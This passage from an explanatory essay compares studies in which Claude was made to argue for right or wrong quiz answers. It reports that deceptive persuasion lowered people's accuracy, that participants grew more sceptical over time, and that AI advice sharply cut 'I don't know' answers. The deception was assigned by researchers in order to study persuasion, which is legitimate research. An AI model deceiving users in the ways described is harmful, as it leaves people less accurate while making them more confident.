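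Truthful persuasion seems to have had some advantage over deception in the quiz. The table shows that people followed Claude nearly twice as often when it was right, but they would often have agreed with a truthful persuader anyway, since people working alone got 70.2 percent of the questions right. Compared with working alone, Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points when it was truthful and lowered it by 15.1 when it was deceptive. These changes were 41 percent of the largest possible gain and 22 percent of the largest possible loss. When the researchers left out 12 questions that more than 90 percent of people had answered correctly alone, the gain was 15.3 points and the loss 10.9.

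The two papers probably found different results mainly because their participants differed in what they already knew. Participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues got about half the questions right on their own, and even when they were at least 90 percent confident, 45 percent of their answers were wrong. The quiz takers in the other paper knew many of the answers, and it is hard to persuade people with a false argument when they already know the relevant fact. They could also win money for being right, while the participants in the experiments by Jones and colleagues could not. The results are compatible if being true makes an argument more persuasive mainly when people know enough to check it.

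### Learning without feedback

The two papers also differ on whether people can learn without being told the answers. The quiz takers were told the right answers only at the end, but they followed Claude's wrong advice less often as the quiz went on, by about 1.6 points per question, or 14 points over the whole quiz. They followed its right advice about as often at the end as at the beginning.

People became more sceptical of Claude after it argued against a right answer and they stayed at least 80 percent confident in that answer. They followed Claude 72.6 percent of the time before this experience and 60.5 percent of the time after it. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues did not plan this analysis, but the size of the drop and the contrast with human persuaders make the result fairly convincing.

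Easy questions may have served as feedback. In one conversation, Claude argued that the *Beagle* was Captain Cook's ship, not Darwin's. A quiz taker who already knew it was Darwin's could tell that Claude was wrong without being shown the answer, and could be more suspicious of its next argument. People were rarely that certain about the physics puzzles. Quiz takers also had ten conversations instead of five, so they had more time to learn.

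### Checking claims when nobody reveals the answer

Most people check a claim because they do not know whether it is true, and they seldom find out later whether the chatbot was right. The second experiment is closest to this situation. Its participants were unsure, had no feedback and followed an always-wrong model 89 percent of the time. The rate is probably lower in everyday use, because the questions were unusually tricky, the model's answers were meant to mislead, and the participants were psychology students who earned nothing for a right answer and could not look anything up.

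In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments in which 3,132 people faced difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong. People could say "I don't know" instead of having to choose an answer. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that access to the advice cut "I don't know" answers from 44 to 3 percent and accuracy from 27 to 9 percent. Much of the fall in accuracy comes from using questions on which the advice was wrong. The drop in "I don't know" answers is more worrying, because people who admit they don't know may look for better evidence. Marcoccia and colleagues found that rewarding right answers and penalizing wrong ones made people follow the advice less and say "I don't know" more often, but still far less often than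 people without AI.

An organization that employs fact-checkers could supply the missing feedback by mixing in claims it has already checked and revealing the answers. This should quickly expose a bad model. With a good model, it would mostly teach people to trust the model more, which would raise their overall accuracy but might make them miss more of its remaining mistakes. Reporting the model's record separately for different kinds of claim would probably help more, because checkers would learn where it fails, but neither paper tested this.

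Someone working alone can ask a chatbot about a subject they know well and see how often it is wrong. The quiz results suggest that people learn from such mistakes. But a model that is reliable on familiar facts may be much less reliable on obscure ones, which people are more likely to need help with.
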